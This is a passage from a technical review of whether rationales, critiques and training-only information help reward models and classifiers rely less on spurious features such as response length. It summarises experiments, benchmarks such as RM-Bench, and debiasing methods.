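The argument also establishes the student's answers only for inputs that the training data cover, and soft labels may not close this gap. In the two-feature example, if the teacher judged by quality alone, a student could match its soft labels equally well by scoring length.

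### Testing the gains

Provodin and colleagues reran several experiments that had seemed to show a benefit from extra information. Two used artificial data from Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in which each example had 50 random numbers as inputs. In the first, the label depended on a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the extra information, z, was the sum without the noise. In the second, only three of the 50 inputs mattered, and z consisted of those three. The original experiments stopped at 200 training examples, and Provodin and colleagues continued with larger training sets.

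| Training examples | Noise-free sum: ordinary training | Noise-free sum: distillation | Relevant inputs: ordinary training | Relevant inputs: distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These figures are accuracies on new examples, and they fit the second view very well. In the first experiment, distillation with 200 examples matched ordinary training with 2,000, and in the second it nearly matched ordinary training with 5,000.

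The second experiment is more like training with explanations, because z identifies the inputs that matter. With 200 examples, the ordinary model was presumably giving weight to some of the other 47 inputs, so the extra information probably changed which inputs the model relied on for a while. But the inputs were independent, so none of the 47 could serve as a shortcut. With correlated inputs, ordinary training would have needed more examples to match the results of training with z, if it matched them at all.

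Other gains disappeared on closer inspection. In a test on handwritten digits, the teacher received images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student received versions shrunk to 7 by 7. Lopez-Paz and colleagues stopped training after 50 passes through the data, when the student was ahead of an ordinary model. Provodin and colleagues trained both for longer, and the difference soon vanished. The student also needed a teacher trained for 50 passes, so it didn't save any computation. It didn't save labels either, because both models used the same examples.

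In another experiment, which involved predicting the forces in the joints of a robot arm, Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher's predictions with zeros, and the student did as well as it ever had. The original code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so raising the temperature pushed the targets towards zero. This alone explained the improvement.

They found something similar with Collier and colleagues' method, which uses information about annotators. Replacing that information with zeros worked equally well, so the benefit came from the network's design. With enough training, this method and ordinary training both converged to the average of the reliable and unreliable labels, as expected from the limit argument.

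Finally, Provodin and colleagues tried both methods on four real datasets. In the online shopping dataset, the task was to predict purchases, and z recorded whether shoppers clicked on an item or added it to their basket. In the heart disease dataset, z included age and income. In the other two datasets, z was a selection of the ordinary inputs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Distillation | Collier and colleagues' method | Teacher, with z in use |
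|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The first two rows give a ranking score (0 is chance, 100 is perfect), and the last two give accuracy in percent. The teacher did better on every dataset, so z was informative. But neither method transferred any of that advantage to a model without z. This makes sense for the shoppers, since a click reveals an intention that the student may be unable to infer from its own inputs.

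The null results are strong evidence against large gains at scale, but three of the datasets have between about 90,000 and 900,000 examples, which left little room for faster learning to show up. The models were also small, with two layers, and the extra information did not resemble written explanations. The researchers measured performance but not which features the models used. Provodin and colleagues say they haven't ruled out a transfer of knowledge from z, the training-only information.

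### How much the information could be worth

In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), the researchers try to put a number on the value of extra information before anyone chooses a method for using it. A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a whole distribution of models. The developer fixes a starting distribution, called the prior, and training shifts it towards models that fit the data. With high probability, the average error on new data is then below a limit that rises and falls with

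training error + (KL + log(1/ε)) / λ

Here KL measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior, so it penalizes complexity. The probability that the bound fails is at most ε, and λ (unrelated to the λ in distillation) sets how strongly training favours a good fit.

Bokov and colleagues compare the lowest bound for models that always have z with the lowest for models that never have it. By this measure, z is valuable if it reduces the training error by more than it increases the complexity penalty, KL/λ. Suppose λ is 100, and z lowers the training error from 0.20 to 0.10 but raises KL from 5 to 9. The error falls by 0.10 and the penalty rises by 4/100, or 0.04, so the net gain is 0.06. Bokov and colleagues multiply this gain by λ to get their measure, which is 6 in this example. It can be estimated from the training data alone.

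This is the value of having z when the model is used, and they treat it as an upper limit on what a student could gain. They also give a condition for the student's bound to be lower than the bound for ordinary training. Roughly, the net gain has to exceed the fit the model loses when z is taken away.

But their first lemma implies that the student can never meet this condition. It shows that ordinary training, as they define it, already has the lowest bound of any distribution of models that work without z, and the student is one of these. So the theory can show that z would help a model that has it in use, but not that a student benefits from having it in training. The student may still make fewer errors, because a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate.

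In their experiments, models trained with z did improve. One task was to estimate the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, where z was each point's cluster. Across different amounts of overlap, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the improvement on new data. The other task was to learn a circular boundary from 50 points, where labels near the boundary were unreliable and z indicated how close each point was to it. The gain shrank towards zero as the researchers added noise to z.

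Both tasks use very little data, and under the second view that is when gains should be largest. The theory also doesn't cover the loss functions in these experiments, so the measure is a rule of thumb there. It may help a developer decide whether to pay for rationales, though Bokov and colleagues warn that it may be hard to compute for large models.

### The reply to the speed argument

Supporters of the first view can accept the limit argument but deny that it covers the cases that matter, such as the unfamiliar answers a policy produces in training. The bounds above hold only for new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they don't apply to these answers.

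The agents in "Tell me why!" are a counterexample to the claim that explanations can only reduce the number of labels needed, because they could never have learned to choose by texture from more rewards of the same kind. But those agents had to predict the explanations, while a student in generalised distillation receives only probabilities.

Another reply is that a teacher can help without predicting the labels accurately. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that it could build invariances into the student, or make the student robust to changes that the teacher expects after training. They compare this to a good prior in Bayesian statistics, because it adds information that the training sample doesn't contain.

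The annotators who gave quality a weight of 0.7 and length a weight of 0.3 would have only a 45% chance of picking the better but much shorter response. A teacher that kept their weight on quality but ignored length would put that chance at 67%. A student that imitated this teacher would move away from the annotators' bias, and more data would make the difference clearer instead of removing it. But someone has to decide that the teacher should ignore length. A teacher that only learns to predict labels from rationales will keep the bias wherever the rationales reveal it.

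Vapnik and Izmailov describe a second mechanism, which can give the student richer information than a probability. The developer picks a few important features of z, trains models to predict them from x, and gives these predictions to the classifier as new inputs. For a reward model, one such input might be an estimate of whether the annotator would say that a response followed the instruction. This could make a useful feature easier to extract, and so change which features the model relies on.

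Vapnik and Izmailov still expect the main benefit to be faster learning. In their account, the teacher produces the training-only information z by looking at the input x, so no rule based on z can be better than the best rule based on x. This argument holds for average accuracy, but it doesn't show which of several equally accurate rules the model learns.

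## The view that it depends on how the explanation enters training

A third view is that explanations have no typical effect, because the outcome depends on whether the model can interpret the explanation and whether training makes the score depend on it. The rationale "B names three animals and the user asked for two" could change which features a reward model relies on, reduce the number of labels it needs, do nothing, or make the model worse.

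This view also comes from work on classifiers. By 2021, researchers had tried many ways of using explanations in training, and some had collected thousands of explanations without any improvement. Hase and Bansal tried to work out when explanations help.

### Targets, inputs and priors

Hase and Bansal describe training as a search for the parameters θ that are most probable given the inputs X and labels Y:

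p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

The first factor on the right measures how well the model fits the labels, and the second, p(θ), is the prior. An explanation can enter training as part of Y (a target), as part of X (an input) or through the prior.

These roles overlap. In a regression with one input, for instance, a teacher can move the estimate anywhere either by adding a single example with a made-up label or by changing the prior. But the roles differ in who has to interpret the explanation. A developer who reads "more accurate" and sets the weight on length to zero has interpreted the explanation and built the result into the prior. The model has to learn what the explanation means if it is an input, but only has to produce it if it is a target, in which case any effect on the labels is a side effect.

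Four earlier studies used written explanations as extra training targets, and none found an improvement on the task itself. Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting its performance. However, a model can switch features without becoming more accurate on ordinary test data. In "Tell me why!", Lampinen and colleagues directly measured which features models relied on and found that predicting explanations had a large effect, while receiving them as inputs didn't help.

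Hase and Bansal nevertheless thought explanations were most promising as inputs. To avoid asking people for new explanations when the model is in use, they had it retrieve explanations that came with similar training examples. It never retrieved an example's own explanation, which might have given away the label. The model still needs the training explanations when it is in use, so they aren't privileged information.

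### The counting task

Hase and Bansal invented a task that let them control what the explanations contained. Each example is a list of 20 integers, and its label depends on whether one integer appears more often than another. The first two numbers in the list determine which integers to count.

In one example, the list begins with 962 and 1. The number 962 stands for two pairs, (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the 1 selects the first pair. The list contains two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. The explanation is "962, 80, 40, 17, 27".

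The 5,000 training examples used 500 such codes, with ten examples for each. The language model RoBERTa could in principle have learned the pairs behind each code from the labels, but without explanations its accuracy was only about 62%. With retrieved explanations, its accuracy rose above 98%. With ten times as many examples (50,000) but no explanations, it reached only 87%.

### Strong and weak features

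Hase and Bansal then tested whether explanations could steer the model away from a spurious feature. The strong feature was the count for the pair that determined the label, and the weak feature was the count for the other pair. The two features always agreed in some training sets and agreed half the time in others. They agreed half the time in every test set, so a model that relied on the weak feature would lose accuracy.

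One kind of explanation listed both pairs, as before, and the model had to choose one using the second number in the list. The other kind named only the relevant pair. Every example came with the correct explanation, which ruled out retrieval errors.

| Explanation | Accuracy when the features agreed half the time in training | Accuracy when they always agreed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lists both pairs | over 99% | about 75% |
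| Names only the pair that matters | about 75% | about 75% |

A model that can't identify which pair matters will score about 75%, because it is right whenever the pairs agree and half the time when they don't. In further tests, listing both pairs kept working at intermediate correlations and failed only when the features agreed perfectly.

This is a problem for the view that explanations change what a model relies on. If that view is right, explanations should help most when the labels cannot separate two features, as with the large red boxes and small blue ones. Here they failed in that case, and even naming the right pair outright didn't work.

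Hase and Bansal warn against expecting the model to interpret explanations as we would. A person might take two extra numbers at the end of a list as an instruction to count them, but as input to the model they were much like the rest of the list. The model had to learn their meaning from the training examples, which was possible only if that meaning affected the labels.

The two-feature model of quality and length shows why an explanation used as an input cannot break a perfect tie. Suppose the reward model also receives a number e, which is 1 when the annotator's reason was quality, and can adjust its weights in response:

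r = (w_q + u_q · e) · quality + (w_l + u_l · e) · length

If the preferred response is always better and longer by d, and e is 1 for every pair, the gap between the scores is (w_q + u_q + w_l + u_l) · d. The loss still depends only on the sum. If all four numbers start at zero, they grow equally, and the model gives quality and length equal weight, as it did without the explanation.

Using the explanation as a prior breaks the tie. For example, the developer could drop e and add a penalty of μ · w_l² to the loss. For any fixed sum of the weights, the total loss is then lowest when w_l is zero, for any positive μ.

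Using the explanation as a target leaves the loss on the preferences unchanged, so it can only help indirectly. For example, it could make quality easier for the model to extract, as may have happened with texture in "Tell me why!".

In one respect, the counting task is less relevant to current reward models, because RoBERTa had no way to interpret "80, 40", while a modern language model can already follow a sentence like "accuracy matters more than length". Hase and Bansal suggested that large models would learn to interpret explanations during pretraining. In the equation above, u_q and u_l would then start at useful values instead of zero.

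Hase and Bansal also tested retrieval on three real datasets and found no significant improvement. On e-SNLI, accuracy went from 91.1% to 91.4%. On TACRED, explanations added 0.3 points to a model trained on 5,000 examples, while 5,000 more examples without explanations added 1.3 points. TACRED had only 169 explanations, though, and none of these tests measured which features the models used.

### Classifiers that write rationales

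Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained models with explanations as targets and checked whether they relied on spurious features. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The family is sitting down for dinner" contradicts "A couple play in the tide with their young son", and the rationale is that the family cannot do both at once. A second task used multiple-choice questions about common sense.

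They trained two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, language models with 140 to 774 million parameters. Some models learned from labels alone, and others learned to write the label followed by a rationale, using human-written examples. Because the label came first, the rationale could not influence it when the model was used, so any effect had to come from training, as with privileged information.

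The sentence dataset, SNLI, has many spurious features. The words "sleeping" and "nobody" tend to appear in contradictions, and when two sentences share many words, one tends to follow from the other. Ross and colleagues collected one set of test examples where such features point to the right answer and another where they point to the wrong one. A model that relies on these features should do much better on the first set than on the second. They also used two existing tests: HANS, which targets reliance on surface syntax, and CAD, in which people edited examples so that the right answer changed.

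With 1,000 training examples, rationales helped the BART and GPT-2 models on the sentence task. For BART-large, the researchers also shuffled the rationales so that they no longer matched their examples.

| Training of BART-large | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy on the hard set | Gap between easy and hard sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.6 | 73.8 | 14.7 |
| Labels and rationales | 85.7 | 75.9 | 12.7 |
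| Labels and shuffled rationales | 84.0 | 71.3 | 18.9 |

The true rationales did better than the shuffled ones, so the benefit did not come only from more text to predict. But the effects are small. The drop in the gap from 14.7 to 12.7 is about as large as its standard error, and the hard set has only 333 examples.

The benefit then faded as Ross and colleagues increased the training data to up to 100,000 examples. For all the BART and GPT-2 models except BART-large, rationales eventually worsened performance on several of the tests for spurious features. The T5 models did worse on HANS with rationales at every amount of data, although the gap between easy and hard sets narrowed for T5-large from 5,000 examples up. Results on the common-sense questions were less consistent, perhaps because that dataset has only 43 detectable spurious features, compared with 3,496 in SNLI.

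If explanations only reduced the number of labels needed, we would expect their benefit to shrink to zero with more data, not to become a loss. Ross and colleagues did not establish the cause of the loss, but one of their early experiments points to a possible one. Models did worse when they saw every example only with its rationale than when they also saw it without one. The researchers suspected overfitting to writing rationales, so this extra task may have interfered with learning from the labels.

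Larger models tended to gain more from rationales, or lose less, than smaller ones in the same family, but this pattern did not hold across families. Today's reward models are often more than ten times larger than the largest model in the study, so the study can't show whether the harm would disappear at that scale.

The content of the rationales mattered too. Rationales explaining why the correct answer was right, such as why you would go to a "pet store" to get a dog, raised BART-large's accuracy on hard common-sense questions by 2.2 points. Rationales explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and cutting the longer rationales to the same maximum length did not remove the drop. Many natural reasons for a preference also explain what is wrong with the rejected response, such as "B names three animals and the user asked for two". A reward model does receive the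 rejected response, however, so criticism of it may be more useful in training it.

Later work also finds that rationales can do harm, but suggests a different reason. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 machine-written rationales for each of 18 tasks. The model learned to write the rationale before the answer, so that the answer could depend on it. Accuracy fell on 11 tasks but rose by more than 40% on all four maths datasets. Rationales also did harm on some tasks in similar tests of other models, with up to 13 billion parameters.

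The benefit was largest on tasks that were hard for a model trained on answers alone. If this carries over to reward models, rationales should help more in judging a mathematical proof than in judging tone. But Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and how well the models' confidence matched it, not which features the models relied on. Hwang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for reward models, using rationale prediction as a baseline for their method.

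### Synthetic critiques as an input

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) gave scalar reward models explanations as inputs. A language model wrote a short critique of each response, and the reward model scored the response and critique together. The reward model received critiques when it was used as well as during training, so they were not privileged information.

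They were not the annotators' reasons either, because the critic assessed one response at a time without knowing which one people had preferred. In effect, the reward model received a second opinion. It could learn to score a response highly whenever the critique was favourable, which might reduce its reliance on length but would also pass on the critic's biases.

Ye and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 human comparisons, trying six critics and three starting models. GPT-4 Turbo was the best critic overall. The table shows the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly without and with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques.

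| Test | Llama 2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 20 → 25 | 25 → 38 | 39 → 38 |
| Hard chat | 64 → 70 | 69 → 80 | 74 → 82 |
| Safety | 60 → 63 | 60 → 69 | 75 → 74 |
| Reasoning | 55 → 75 | 72 → 85 | 90 → 87 |
| PandaLM (instruction following) | 25 → 42 | 37 → 51 | 63 → 51 |

The two base models improved on every test. Command R, the 35-billion-parameter base model after further training, mostly got worse. Ye and colleagues suspect that Command R was already good at judging preferences because it had trained on many of them. Weak critics could harm even a base model. Critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat lowered the 7B model's reasoning score from 55 to 43.

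The hard chat test is the most relevant to spurious features, because it includes pairs in which the worse response is superficially appealing. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped all three models on this test, including Command R. This suggests that good critiques made the scores depend less on surface features, though the test does not vary one feature at a time.

The ordinary chat scores suggest otherwise. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs wrongly is probably relying on some feature that the worse responses in that test tend to have. Critiques barely changed this for the 7B model. More labels seemed to help. In a separate experiment with a Command model, Ye and colleagues report a score of 91 on ordinary chat after scaling up to 10,000 pairs.

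That experiment used up to 200,000 pairs. Training on 5,000 pairs with critiques from a larger model, Command R+, worked about as well as training on 90,000 plain pairs, but with 200,000 pairs the critiques no longer made much difference. Command R+'s critiques therefore seem to have reduced the number of labels needed. But 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat even 200,000 plain pairs, and Ye and colleagues estimate from this that one pair with a good critique is worth about 40 without.

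It is hard to compare critiques with labels in this way, because the critic also helps when the reward model is in use. GPT-4 Turbo may spot a bug in some code that the reward model would miss however many labels it had trained on. To check whether the reward model was just copying its critic, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to rate the responses directly. It ranked only 7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, far fewer than the reward models that used its critiques. However, many of its errors were ties on a scale from 0 to 10, so this figure may understate its ability to tell good responses from bad ones. A better test would be to train a reward model with critiques and then evaluate it without them.

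### Reward models that write their own critiques

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for a separate critic in use. Their reward model, CLoud, writes a critique of a response and then gives a score based on both. Training has three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques of the training responses by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
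2. It writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the larger model's.
3. It learns to score responses using its own critiques, while continuing to practise writing them.

The loss in the last step is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred, its critique) − r(rejected, its critique)) + λ · (loss on writing the critiques)

where λ sets the importance of the writing. Only the larger model's critiques are privileged information.

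Ankner and colleagues found that the second step was essential. In use, CLoud has only its own critiques, so a scoring layer trained on the larger model's critiques would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. This is good evidence for the third view, because the same labels and the same teacher gave different results depending on how the critiques entered training.

On RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, CLoud beat a plain scalar model by 4.7 points with eight billion parameters and by 5.8 points with 70 billion. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, CLoud's win rate was higher by only 1.8 and 0.9 points, respectively. Llama 3.1 405B judged these responses and had also supplied the preference labels and original critiques used in training, so some of the win-rate gain may reflect a closer match to that model's preferences.

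Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, compared several of these methods using the same data and the same instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. In their own method, Critic-RM, the model that will become the reward model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score, so the method needs no larger model. They keep a pair of responses only if the average scores agree with the human preference. In the version shown here, they then keep the two critiques that the model rates highest.

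| Method | RewardBench overall | RewardBench hard chat | CrossEval (unfamiliar tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 86.4 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 87.3 | 76.8 | – |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Critic-RM | 90.5 | 79.6 | 74.7 |

CLoud's advantage over a plain reward model was only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.8 in the original experiment. This fits the earlier finding that critiques help less when the starting model is already strong. Critic-RM did better, surpassing the standard reward model with only 10% of the labelled data. It kept its lead with all the data, so within the range tested it did more than reduce the number of labels needed.

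Performance dropped when Yu and colleagues left out the filtering, especially on hard chat. Critic-RM's training focuses first on writing critiques and shifts towards scoring later, and performance also dropped when they reversed this order or kept the mix constant. But agreement with the human label is a weak check on a critique, because a critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *EnGRICH* (2026) goes further by breaking a model's critique into separate claims and matching them against human ones.

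## Tests that separate faster learning from a change of features

Most of the experiments described so far measured accuracy, usually on data similar to the training data. Accuracy on such data cannot distinguish faster learning from a change of features, because a spurious feature that predicts the labels in training also predicts them in the held-out data.

Suppose the differences in quality and length between two responses follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.99. A reward model that scores only quality always picks the better response, and one that weights quality and length equally picks it 97.7% of the time. If the held-out labels are right 84% of the time, as in the estimate for the InstructGPT contractors, the two models agree with the labels 84% and 82.5% of the time. That 1.5-point gap is not much larger than the variation Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward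 models that differed only in their random seeds.

Standard benchmarks can have the same weakness. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface cues in RewardBench 2, a widely used set of test responses. In the benchmark's safety questions, an apologetic refusal identified the label with 100% precision, so a reward model could do well on those responses just by rewarding apologies.

Four other tests come closer to an answer.

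### Increasing the number of labels

A developer can train one reward model with explanations and another on the same labels without them, then repeat this with more labels. If explanations only speed up learning, the model trained without them should eventually catch up. If they change which features the model relies on, a gap should remain. On the third view, the gap should close for some training methods but not others.

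On ordinary test data the gap may close in every case, because a model that relies on length can be almost as accurate as one that doesn't. The curve is more informative when the test pairs separate quality from length.

The curve also needs to cover enough comparisons. In the two-feature model, it took about 80,400 comparisons to estimate the weight on length precisely at a correlation of 0.99, so a curve that stopped at 10,000 could appear to show a lasting gap even if the plain model would later have caught up. Hwang and colleagues plot this kind of curve for their own method.

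A gap between the two models may also have a cause other than the extra information. Provodin and colleagues found that one gap disappeared when they trained both models for longer, and another remained when they replaced the extra information with zeros.

Finally, the result may apply to only one kind of explanation. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), a later version of the study by Just and colleagues, reports that general rationales reduced the number of labels needed by more than detailed ones did. Its theoretical analysis suggests that this is because details unrelated to the preference give the model more to learn without helping it predict the label.

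### Reversing the correlation

In a correlation-reversed test, the spurious feature goes with the worse response. If the correlation in the example above were −0.99, the model with equal weights would pick the better response only 52.3% of the time, while the model that scores only quality would still always be right. Explanations that change which features the model relies on should therefore produce a large gain on this test that lasts as more labels are added. If explanations only speed up learning, the gain should shrink with more labels.

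In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind. For maths and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept a right one and a wrong one. For general chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. They produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The correct chat responses averaged 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles.

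In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct response saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A version that wrongly said "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the wrong one gives nine combinations. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy pairs, both have the same style in the Normal pairs, and the wrong response has the richer style in the Hard pairs. In training data, the preferred response is usually longer and more heavily formatted, so the Hard pairs test the reward model with that correlation reversed.

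| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The last two rows come from *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), who estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the model's errors on the three kinds of test pair. They then reweighted the training data to improve Hard at the expense of Easy, and trained again. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, but overall accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 66.4%, so a developer who looked at that figure alone would have missed the change. The researchers used no explanations. They also chose the weights using RM-Bench itself, so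 the result doesn't show that the model ignores style on other data.

A reward model can score well on Hard by penalising length and formatting, so a high Hard score alone can mislead. SOLAR has the best Hard accuracy in the table but does worse on Easy than on Normal, which suggests that it penalises longer, more formatted responses. A model that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

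### Editing one feature

The most direct way to measure reliance on a feature is to edit that feature in a response and see how much the score changes. If explanations change reliance, adding filler should affect the scores of models trained with and without explanations differently, however many labels both have. That difference should disappear as labels increase if explanations only reduce the number of labels needed.

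The difficulty is that an edit usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite responses and found that it corrected typos even when told to change nothing except one feature. Their solution was to rewrite each response twice. For a response that has the feature, the procedure is:

1. Rewrite the response to remove the feature.
2. Rewrite the result to restore the feature.
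3. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.

GPT-4o produced both rewrites, so incidental changes such as corrected typos should cancel out. For responses that lack the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score. One review with typos scored −7.6, and a rewrite beginning with a consonant scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But a second rewrite, which restored the vowel, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became less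 accurate as they added more.

The method assumes that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption may not hold for length, because GPT-4o might add a useful example when it lengthens an answer and drop a necessary step when it shortens one.

Double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than comparing the average scores of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting, and their reward models still scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time.

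The rate at which people prefer the edited version is a better target than zero, because people sometimes like the edit too. Reward models in the same study preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists as well.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends editing to 12 features, including an emotional tone, a confident manner and citations of authorities. In one example, a wrong answer cites an invented book to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The paper's benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers both scalar and generative reward models. It counts only cases that a model judged correctly before the edit, which helps to separate bias from errors the model would have made anyway. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses edits, in both directions, to check proposed explanations of a reward model's scores.

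A test of one feature can miss a shift to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that reducing a reward model's preference for length can increase its reliance on correlated features, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. Averaging results across models could also hide biases that run in opposite directions. In *One Bias After Another*, researchers lengthened correct answers to maths questions from about 171 words to 477. This made an older reward model more likely to prefer the correct answers to wrong ones, but made several newer models less likely to do so.

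### Replacing the explanations

Even a real change in the features a model relies on may not come from the content of the explanations. To check, a developer can train another model on shuffled or irrelevant explanations of the same length. If the content matters, the benefit should disappear. That result would rule out the possibility that any additional training task would have helped. It would not separate a change of features from faster learning, because the benefit would depend on the content in either case.

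Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this test on models that answer questions about images. Such models often guess from the question alone, for instance by giving the most common answer to that type of question. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this habit because its common answers differ between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved results on it by training models to respond to the parts of an image that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues instead trained models to respond to irrelevant or random parts. The table shows the results for HINT.

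| Training | Accuracy when common answers change | Accuracy on an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| No marked regions | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| No regions, but a penalty on every answer | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The content of the explanations made almost no difference to the gain. A penalty that lowered the scores of all answers, right or wrong, worked as well as the explanations did. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods helped by making the models fit the training data less closely, so that they forgot which answers were common. A model can therefore improve on a correlation-reversed test by forgetting a shortcut, without learning anything better.

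Models trained on the relevant regions were more likely than the others to base correct answers on the right part of the image, but they did so for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that the models' inputs often lacked the information that the marked regions were supposed to contain. They found that visual grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this. A reward model could face a similar problem. A rationale such as "the citation in A is fake" may be of little use to a model that cannot check citations.

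The result also depends on which explanations replace the real ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations describing the agent's surroundings but not its behaviour sometimes helped a little, while random explanations did not. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations in a language model's prompt. Swapping explanations between examples of the same task had mixed effects, while explanations from other tasks consistently hurt. If accuracy decides most preferences, the rationale "B is more accurate" will often remain true after shuffling, so a shuffled set could still teach the model that accuracy matters.

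Shuffled explanations can also do harm, which makes real ones look better than they are, so a fair test compares real explanations with both shuffled ones and labels alone. In the BART-large experiment by Ross and colleagues, real explanations narrowed the gap between easy and hard examples by 6.2 points compared with shuffled ones, but by only 2.0 points compared with labels alone.

### Features a model represents and features it uses

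A model can contain information about a feature without using it. A scalar reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers h, its internal representation. Its last layer then computes the score from a list of weights w:

r = w · h + b

If a simple classifier can predict from h whether an answer is correct, the model represents correctness. But the score may hardly depend on correctness if w gives little weight to the part of h that encodes it.

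Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show that a classifier can learn one feature well and still be misled by another. In one task, a classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. It did worst on birds against the wrong kind of background, where its worst-group accuracy was about 74%. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy rose to almost 94%, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

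They then retrained only the last layer of the network, using a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method also worked on text, raising worst-group accuracy in detecting toxic comments from 55.6% to 70.1%.

Retraining the last layer can't help if the network never learned the better feature. This happened when Kirichenko and colleagues paired an easy shortcut with a much harder feature and made the two agree in every training example. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left models susceptible to spurious correlations.

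For reward models, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the weights of the last layer. They find a direction C in the representation that varies with a feature such as length, and reduce the score's dependence on it:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

λ sets the strength of the edit. The edits raised five reward models' average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%, while fine-tuning the models with an established debiasing method reached only 56.8%. The edits did not change the representation, so the models must already have contained useful information that their scores didn't fully reflect. On Arena-StyleConflict, a correlation-reversed test built from people's votes on chatbot answers, one model's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

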